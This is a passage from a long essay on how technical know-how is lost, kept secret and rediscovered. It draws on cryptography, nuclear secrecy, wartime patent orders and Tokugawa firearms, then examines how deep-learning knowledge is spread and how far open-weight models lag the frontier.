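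Dwight Read similarly argued in 2006 that Tasmania's simple tools were adequate for its climate and food supply, and he objected to Henrich's assumption that learners copy the best practitioner. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly that population size matters much less in models where children learn mainly from their parents or people follow the majority, and that anthropologists have not shown which kind of learning was typical in prehistory. They also found the archaeological evidence for a population effect weak, in Tasmania and elsewhere.

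Henrich and his co-authors replied that N is the number of people who share information, which can differ greatly from the census population. An island of 1,000 people who trade with their neighbours may have a larger N than an isolated island of 3,000. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can now work out who learned from whom thousands of years ago.

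The critics' case is strongest against the claim that population size explains particular losses in prehistory. They have not refuted the narrower claim that a hard skill with very few learners is at risk of being lost. Few people knew the methods for Greek fire and Segato's petrification either, but secrecy or a sudden death contributed more to those losses than copying errors did.

### What writing and machine copying change

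Henrich's Tasmanians passed on skills by demonstration and speech. Writing and drawings lower α, because a learner can check a result against the page and does not depend on one teacher's memory. If drawings halved α and left β unchanged, a craft's α/β would drop from 9 to 4.5, and its critical number N* would fall from about 4,500 to about 50. Once α/β is below 0.577, the formula gives an N* of less than one, so a single learner in each generation would be enough.

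The ratio of α to β matters more than α alone. Detailed instructions may also make learners' results more alike, which lowers β and removes some lucky improvements. If instructions halved both α and β, the critical number would stay the same and the skill would decline half as fast. When a machine copies a computer file exactly, both terms are zero and the content neither improves nor decays. The file can sit unused for a century without loss if the storage survives and somebody can still read the format.

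This applies only to what the record contains. Copying a file exactly does not reduce α for the skill of using it, and the copy repeats any omission in the original. The team that remade Fogbank found this when the old records failed to mention an impurity that nobody had noticed. Rocketdyne taped interviews with builders to add their tricks of the trade to the record, but the interviewers could capture only what the builders knew they knew. A builder who tolerated a misplaced hole without thinking about it might never have mentioned it.

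Engineers can sometimes get around a lost skill by removing the need for it. The F-1's builders joined thousands of parts with hand welds, which the NASA team admired but did not plan to repeat. The F-1B's designers meant to form large pieces by machine and to replace the engine's intricate mechanical starting sequence with computer control. They would no longer have needed the welders' lost skill, but they would have needed people who could make and program the machines. Because those people also work for other industries, far more of them stay in practice than a rocket engine alone could support. Deep learning likewise has many more practitioners than the few thousand in Henrich's examples, although only some of them have trained the largest models.

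## How long withheld knowledge stays secret

Unlike a craft with too few learners, a suppressed technology still has people who know how it works. They can hide the idea, so that outsiders do not know how to do something, or even that it can be done. The idea then stays secret until somebody leaks it, steals it or discovers it independently. A government can also leave the idea public and restrict its use through laws, licences or control of workshops, which works for as long as people enforce or accept the restrictions.

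A halt on AGI would mainly restrain use, but it might also hide some ideas. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the United States could classify sensitive AI research, with its law on nuclear secrets as a precedent.

A useful measure of how long an idea stays hidden is the time between its first discovery and its first independent rediscovery. Cryptography is the closest parallel to AI research because a cryptographic method is an algorithm. It is easy to copy, and someone who thinks of it can usually check it without a factory or rare materials.

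### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces spent a great deal on delivering keys safely. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encode a message, and keeps secret a second key that decodes it. Secure internet payments depend on it.

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects British ones. Singh describes him in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* as quirky, with a reputation for solving other people's impossible problems, which is probably why his superiors gave him this one. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he and everybody else thought secure communication obviously required a shared secret, so there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly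 impossible".

Ellis changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which nobody else could do without knowing what had been added. The system was impractical, but it showed Ellis that a recipient who took part in the encryption did not need to share a secret beforehand, contrary to the principle that everybody had accepted. He then asked whether ordinary written messages could work the same way. In bed one night, he proved in a few minutes that they could in theory, and he wrote up the proof in January 1970.

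The proof gave no usable method, and Ellis says his number theory was too weak to find one. Clifford Cocks, another GCHQ mathematician, supplied it in November 1973. In his scheme the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns a message M, written as a number, into a coded message C:

C = Mᴺ mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18, the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 35. A recipient who knows the two primes can recover the message by dividing 18⁵ by 7 and 18³ by 5. Both leave a remainder of 2, and the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either prime is 2 itself. An eavesdropper who knows only N would have to split it into its primes, which is easy for 35 but was impractically slow, by any method then known, for a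 number hundreds of digits long.

In January 1974 a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, described another scheme, and he later thought of a simpler version in which two people agree publicly on a base x and a modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ mod q, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ mod q. Each raises the number he receives to his own secret power, and both get xᵃᵇ mod q, which they can use as a key.

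Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976, and that November they published the same simpler scheme as Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in April 1977 with RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years on the general idea, more than three on Cocks's method and between two and three on Williamson's. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

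The people guarding the secret underestimated how close outsiders were to discovering it. Bomgardner reports in *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), that Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's first paper in July 1976 and wrote that they had little idea how to put it into practice. Diffie and Hellman had a method about a month later. In October, an NSA official recorded that the technique was "no longer" a secret.

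GCHQ kept secret for much longer that it had invented the technique first. Diffie had heard something by September 1982, when he took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had invented it. Ellis deflected. GCHQ announced the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016), then the agency's director, released the original 1970 papers, saying that 46 years seemed "a long enough wait". By then cryptographers already had the method, so few people had any reason to look into its history.

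Secrecy also kept the idea from the people with the most use for it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. An army can send keys down its chain of command, whereas businesses and private citizens need to communicate securely with strangers. He also says that digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, did not occur to the British. He probably goes too far in saying that they did not see a solution to the problem of delivering keys, since Ellis starts his account with that problem and Hannigan attributes the slow start to the high cost of computing. But the first military device to use the technique dates from the 1980s, well after academics had published it.

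### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, had planted a hidden weakness.

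Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gave the real reason for the secrecy. His team at IBM knew by 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

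An attacker who knows one message and its coded form still does not know the secret key, which DES mixes into the message sixteen times, in steps called rounds. Differential cryptanalysis avoids the key by comparing two messages. The mixing uses an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. If a and b are corresponding pieces of the two messages and k is a piece of the key, then:

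(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. Each round then passes the bits through lookup tables that scramble them, and some output differences occur more often than others. In one of the DES tables, a certain input difference produces the same output difference in 8 of 32 pairs. The attacker strings likely differences together across the rounds, has the machine encrypt a vast number of message pairs, and looks for pairs that end with the predicted difference. Those pairs reveal parts of the key. IBM's designers chose tables that made every such chain very unlikely.

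Outsiders found the method between 1988 and 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against a Japanese cipher called FEAL, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, reported that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and any version with up to fifteen rounds faster than trying every key. They later extended the attack to the full sixteen rounds of DES, but it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible to obtain.

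Coppersmith had an interest in clearing his own design of suspicion, but the outsiders' results support him. DES resisted an attack that broke comparable ciphers, which is unlikely to be luck. The gap was at least fourteen to sixteen years, and it could be longer because the NSA has not said when its staff first knew of the attack.

Researchers had the DES tables throughout and worked out several of the design rules from them alone, but nobody published the attack the rules were meant to stop. As with the captured Byzantine tubes for spraying Greek fire, having the finished object was not enough to recover the knowledge behind it. Biham and Shamir note in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier knowledge of the attack only shortly before their book went to the publisher.

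### Nuclear secrets

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful successor to the atomic bomb, in 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate kind of bomb in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968.

These gaps of 3, 5, 15 and 16 years reflect more than how long the secret lasted. China and France had no atomic bomb in 1952 and had to build one first. The Soviet Union had received some early American ideas from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and French participants later said they learned from a British hint in 1967 which of their own proposals to pursue. All four countries also knew from 1952 that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

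In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon on technology, concluded that classified scientific information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and that one year was a more reasonable assumption. The task force, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, allowed for leaks and espionage as well as independent discovery. It noted that secrecy had not long delayed Britain or China in getting the hydrogen bomb.

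The estimate was the judgement of experienced people, not a count of cases. For China, "not for long" meant fifteen years after the American test, though less than three years after its own first atomic bomb. Two of the four cryptographic secrets above also lasted more than five years. The task force may have been right about ordinary military research, which many people handle and foreign engineers are already pursuing, but its figure fits small, closely held discoveries less well.

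#### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested atomic bombs, and American officials wondered which would be the "nth". They also wanted to know how much protection secrecy gave, so the Livermore laboratory ran an experiment. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it lasted from May 1964 to April 1967 and involved three physicists, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, who had new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. Their task was to produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified sources.

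Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that the students submitted their design after three years of part-time work. They began in a university library and found a good deal in material from Atoms for Peace, an American programme that promoted civilian nuclear energy abroad. To run a test, they gave a written description of it to an intermediary, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back.

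The laboratory did not tell them whether they had succeeded until they had briefed officials at a series of government agencies. A Livermore designer then said that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. The National Security Archive, a research group, obtained the project's summary report in the 1990s and quotes its conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

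Nautilus concludes that the obstacle to a bomb was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic principles about twenty years after the first bombs. It is weaker evidence about the full know-how needed to build a bomb, because nobody built the design and the judgement rests on the calculations and opinions of the laboratory's own experts. The experts who calculated the test results also knew how real weapons behaved, whereas a country working alone would have had to run and interpret real experiments itself. The physicists never had to make a part, enlist a factory or deal with a flawed material, and the American, Soviet and British programmes had needed thousands of staff for that work.

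The slow spread of the weapons since then supports the same distinction. Five more countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and gave them up. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful programmes relied almost entirely on their own citizens rather than foreign experts, and often sent some of those citizens abroad to train at civilian laboratories.

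#### The Progressive case

The design principle of the hydrogen bomb remained officially secret for 27 years after the first test. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article about it by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with limited scientific training. Morland had worked from unclassified books and articles, interviews and factory tours. He wanted to show that secrecy prevented public debate about the weapons without keeping them from other governments.

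American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if its author has never seen a classified document. In March 1979 a federal judge ordered the magazine The Progressive not to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. By going to court, the government confirmed that Morland was close to the truth, which readers could not otherwise have known. In September a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who researched nuclear weapons in his spare time. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

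Because the case ended this way, no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Mark and Scher expect the same problem if a government tries to classify AI research. American courts presume that an order preventing publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

### Comparing the gaps

| Idea | First discovery | Independent rediscovery | Gap |
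|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, general idea | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Academic cryptographers, 1988 to 1990 | At least 14 to 16 years |
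| Hydrogen bomb, by other governments | United States, tested 1952 | Soviet Union 1955, Britain 1957, China 1967, France 1968 | 3, 5, 15 and 16 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, by a private citizen | United States, tested 1952 | Morland, 1979 | 27 years |

The table probably understates how long secrets last, because it includes a case only after the first discoverers have disclosed what they knew and someone else has found it too. It leaves out any idea that one agency still holds alone.

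Software flaws provide a much larger sample. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret in order to exploit them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year and that a flaw remained usable for 6.9 years on average. The same year, Trey Herr, Schneier and a colleague used different data and estimated a rediscovery rate several times higher. A flaw is a narrower discovery than a new branch of cryptography, and many more people are looking for flaws. Even so, RAND's average falls within the range of the cryptographic cases.

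### Patents under secrecy orders

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office then suspended the patent, and an inventor who disobeyed risked prison. During the Second World War it issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them at once on 30 November 1945.

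In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war. He compared the once-secret patents with other patents of the same type and year, and with about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed and decided not to keep secret.

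Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as other patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore compared inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. An invention from 1940 could stay under a secrecy order for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, but officials seem to have applied much the same standard throughout.

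Among firms without a wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same difference among open patents. Gross found no such pattern for inventions that officials had reviewed but not restricted. The shortfall in citations to the earlier secret patents was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and then faded. He describes this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, though the knowledge later came back into use.

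Firms were slower to recover. Those with a high share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest in small firms and firms without government contracts, which could neither sell a secret invention nor easily get paid for it. Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents, though Gross thinks this explanation fits large firms better than small ones.

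To measure commercial use, he searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues. In the 1949 and mid-1950s editions, they appeared about as often as terms from the other patents.

The orders also seem to have worked. Before 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents appeared in patents and books no more often than other new words did, and then their use jumped in both. This is evidence that thousands of inventions could be kept secret for several years, but it comes from a war, when other security rules restricted publication and much of the world's research was under military control. Comparing words would also miss anyone who reinvented a device and called it something else. Gross notes that two of the secret applications,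 both on cryptography, did not become patents until 2000.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Early modern Japan is the usual example of a country that kept a technology, in this case firearms, but gave up using it. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making their own. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used about 3,000 gunners to win the battle of Nagashino. By the end of the century, Perrin claimed, Japan had more guns than any country in Europe.

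The Tokugawa family then united the country and ruled it from 1603 to 1868. From 1607, by Perrin's account, the government concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required makers to get a licence for each order, and approved few orders except its own, which it gradually reduced. Guns played a large part in putting down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638, and then had almost no military role for two centuries. Perrin attributed this to Japan's large warrior class, which resented being shot by peasants, to the sword's value as a mark of rank, and to the difficulty of invading the islands. He wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a society can choose to return to an earlier technology.

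Historians of Japan have challenged both his facts and his explanation. Conrad Totman criticised the book soon after it appeared. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used to protect crops from wild animals. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and gunnery schools went on teaching. Peace also explains much of the change without any rejection of the gun. Japan fought almost no battles after 1638, so its warriors had little military use for guns or swords.

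Perrin's critics are right that Japan did not give up the gun, but a more limited version of his claim holds. The Tokugawa government controlled firearms production for more than two hundred years, and Japan kept the know-how but lost its place among the leading gunmakers. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese smiths could still make guns, but of a kind that Europeans had long since replaced. Engineers in the domain of Saga were already casting iron cannon in a furnace they had built from a Dutch manual after repeated failures. Over the next fifteen years, Japanese lords bought large numbers of modern rifles from abroad.

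The Tokugawa restraint depended on conditions that few governments have had. One authority controlled the whole country, had no war to fight, and tightly limited contact with foreigners. Control ended quickly once a rival with better weapons appeared. A halt on AGI that covered every major country would remove the rival, but it would have to rely on agreement between governments, whereas the Tokugawa could give orders.

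### What makes a secret last

Secrets last longer when few people could discover them. In the early 1970s, only a small number of people outside governments worked on cryptography. Public-key cryptography attracted many more, and by the late 1980s several researchers had come close to discovering differential cryptanalysis within about two years of one another, mostly while attacking the same Japanese cipher. That timing suggests that the technique stayed secret until the public field was large enough to discover it, and it might have come out years earlier if the field had grown sooner.

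Costly experiments further limit how many people can rediscover a secret. Anybody with pencil, paper and the right training could have found Cocks's method, and an amateur can now test it on a home computer. A country that wanted to test a hydrogen bomb needed an atomic bomb first. Cost protects the product more than the idea behind it. In the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists working part-time designed an atomic bomb, but the laboratory did not ask them to build it.

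Secrets also last when outsiders have no evidence that there is anything to find, or have false evidence that there is not. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues in America withheld a measurement showing that a common material would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to an official history cited by Mark and Scher, German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a much scarcer alternative.

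A simple calculation shows why it helps to know that something is possible. Suppose a research manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a method exists. If it does exist, each year of work has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. By Bayes' rule, the manager's confidence that the method exists after n years without success should be:

p(n) = (0.2 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ)

After four years without success, p has fallen from 20 per cent to about 9. A manager who gives up below 10 per cent would stop then, even though a team has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of failing for four years when the method does exist. If the manager knows that a rival has succeeded, p stays at 1 however long the team fails, and a team that keeps going will succeed after five years on average. The figures are invented, but they show how a rival's success can lead to discovery without making anyone a better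 researcher, by persuading people to start and stopping them from giving up. The Soviet government reacted in this way to the American atomic bombs, and Dobson said that his team's big advantage over the first designers was that "we knew it could work".

A hint about the form of the answer helps more, because it raises the chance of success in each year of work. Ellis's proof showed his colleagues that a method could exist and roughly what its parts had to do. They still needed almost four years to find one, so knowing that a method is possible does not replace skill. But according to Simon Singh's *The Code Book* (1999), Cocks, who had studied number theory at university and was new to GCHQ, solved the problem in about half an hour after a colleague described it to him.

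It is hard to use a technology without revealing that it is possible. GCHQ and IBM could hide their discoveries for years partly because nothing they did in public revealed that there was a discovery to make. A company that sells access to an AI system but withholds its training methods still shows every competitor what such a system can do.

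## Where the know-how of deep learning is kept

Most of the know-how of deep learning is public. Researchers have written it up in papers and textbooks, programmers share the code, several companies give away finished models, and tens of thousands of people work in the field. The companies that build the most capable systems keep a smaller part secret. A government can close a laboratory much more easily than it can recall a textbook, so a halt on AGI would affect the public and secret parts differently.

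### Papers, textbooks and code

Deep learning researchers publish quickly and mostly for free. They usually post a paper before any journal or conference accepts it, using arXiv, a public server that holds about three million papers in physics, mathematics, computing and related fields. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and accepted about 5,300. The best-known textbook, *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville (2016), is free to read online. Books are also starting to cover newer practice. In 2026 Nathan Lambert announced on his site Interconnects that he had finished a book on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

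Almost everyone in the field writes programs with one of a few free software frameworks, such as PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017, or Google's TensorFlow and JAX. These frameworks include code that researchers once had to write themselves, such as the code that calculates how each parameter should change. Programmers usually download shared code with Git, a tool that by default copies a project's whole history, so every working copy is also a backup.

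In 2020 GitHub, the largest host of such projects, stored a snapshot of its active public projects in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, where it is meant to survive a disaster. The snapshot holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, which the film's makers expect to last a thousand years. It dates from 2 February 2020, so it includes PyTorch, TensorFlow and the code for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GitHub left out large binary files such as trained parameters. Anyone who recovered the film would have the methods of 2020 but would still need computers to run them.

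### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, copy and run. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. There are fewer separate copies than that, since one user or automated system may download the same file repeatedly, but nobody could track down even a small fraction of a billion. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once developers release the weights, they can never withdraw the model, and other people can pass on copies and run them on private machines.

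An open-weight model preserves more know-how than most surviving objects do. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model and train it further, whereas the Bulgarians could not operate the Byzantine tubes they captured. But nobody can tell from the model's billions of parameters which data the developers chose, what settings they used or which attempts failed. Cryptographers were in a similar position when they had the DES cipher's tables but not the reasons for them.

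### People

The NeurIPS conference used about 20,000 reviewers in 2025, and they are only some of the people who can train a neural network. These people work in many countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers the conference accepted in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth of the field, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, while 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China.

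Far fewer people have built a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 authors in its 2024 report on its V3 model. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 contributors, though many of them presumably never worked on the central training run. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked up the careers of DeepSeek's authors in 2025 and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. People can therefore now learn the skill without spending time at American companies or universities.

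*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Practical experience therefore accumulates in firms that can forbid their staff to publish. But these firms also compete for staff, so people carry what they have learned from one firm to another.

### Which steps are public

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. Engineers everywhere follow much the same sequence of steps to build these models, but outsiders can look up far more about some steps than others.

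| Step | What it involves | What is public | What leading companies withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the layout of the network | The transformer design and many variations on it | Sizes and modifications of their best models |
| Training loop | Predicting words, measuring the error, adjusting the parameters | Everything essential | Little that affects the principle |
| Data preparation | Collecting, filtering and mixing trillions of words | Several large data sets, with their filtering rules | Their own sources, filters and proportions |
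| Very large runs | Keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks | Some reports and one detailed logbook | Most of the accumulated experience |
| Fine-tuning | Training further on examples of good answers | The methods and many sets of examples | Their own examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarding successful attempts at tasks | The main algorithms | Tasks, scoring rules and settings |

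Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It lets a network weigh all the earlier words in a passage when it predicts the next one, and nearly every leading language model uses some form of it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has published a small version in which the network and the training loop each take about 300 lines of code, so a student can read both in an afternoon.

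Data preparation is one of the steps that companies keep most secret, partly for legal reasons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the American company Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company that published its list of sources might give evidence to future plaintiffs. Secrecy about data is therefore a poor guide to how much skill it takes to prepare.

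Published accounts of very large training runs show why experience matters. In 2022, Meta trained a language model called OPT on about a thousand chips and released the team's logbook. Machine failures forced the team to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Engineers who work through such a run learn which warning signs need action, much as the builders of the F-1 rocket engine learned which flaws it could tolerate. Others can learn some of this judgement from the logbook.

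In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 how much this could improve a model's reasoning, but it did not publish its method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the main algorithm and results for its own model, R1, but withheld the training data and code.

### How much companies publish now

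OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights and training procedures secret, starting with GPT-3 in 2020.

Wan and colleagues have tried to measure the change by scoring companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points in the last year and OpenAI's by 14. Some of the fall may come from the method, because the team rewrote many of the questions and had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies. But the team also found companies that had stopped disclosing information, including AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

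Developers who release a model don't necessarily explain it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30 points in 2025, below the overall average. IBM, which is much less prominent in the field, scored 95.

*Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, data set size or training time for several of the largest. The index also found that 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 were released without training code, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

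Companies still publish many papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 3,578 on generative AI by corporate labs between 2020 and March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, it attributed only 64 of these to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic, although other researchers cite both companies' work heavily. The study found some evidence of a broad decline in publishing from 2023 to 2024, which was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was holding work back from competitors.

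The decline is also visible at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five of them and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than before, perhaps because they are closer to academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the proportion of industry-funded papers has dropped by 14 per cent since 2020. These are modest declines from a high level. More importantly, reports on the leading models now omit the details a competitor would need, a change that counts of papers don't capture.

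The secret share of this know-how could grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with a model that could do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected public release. The interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting.

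### How fast outsiders catch up

If the secret part were large and hard to rediscover, companies without it would fall steadily further behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures the gap with an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private, by an average of four months. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

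For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore roughly matched the leading models of November 2025, but by April the leading models scored about 158.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that such lags usually count the months since the leaders reached the outsiders' present ability, not the months the outsiders will need to reach the leaders' present ability. The second number is a forecast and could be much larger. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) independently finds the same pattern on a different index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from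 the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but trailed the best closed model by 9 points.

AISI measured the lag only in cyber security, using 70 short tasks and long simulated attacks on a computer network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long ones, it did as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and warns that its results don't show how large the lag is in other abilities.

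It also warns that the narrowing may not continue, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026. Later tests suggest the caution was justified. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described as a rival to the best American models on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in dangerous cyber capabilities. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on exploiting software flaws, it trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Amodei had an interest in the matter as a competitor, but his estimate held up better than the general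 benchmarks implied.

More generally, public benchmarks may make outsiders' models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private figure may be slightly too large, because testers often run open-weight models through outside suppliers whose software can make them perform worse. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months still gives a lag of less than a year. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

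Small public rebuilds test the open part of the know-how more directly. In October 2025 Karpathy published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage from raw text to a working chat assistant. Anyone could train the smallest version in about four hours on eight rented chips, for around $100. It could hold a simple conversation but made many mistakes. By early 2026 he reported matching GPT-2 for less than $100, compared with the $43,000 he estimated it had cost to train in 2019. These rebuilds do not test the skills that matter only at a very large scale.

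### What the lags cannot show

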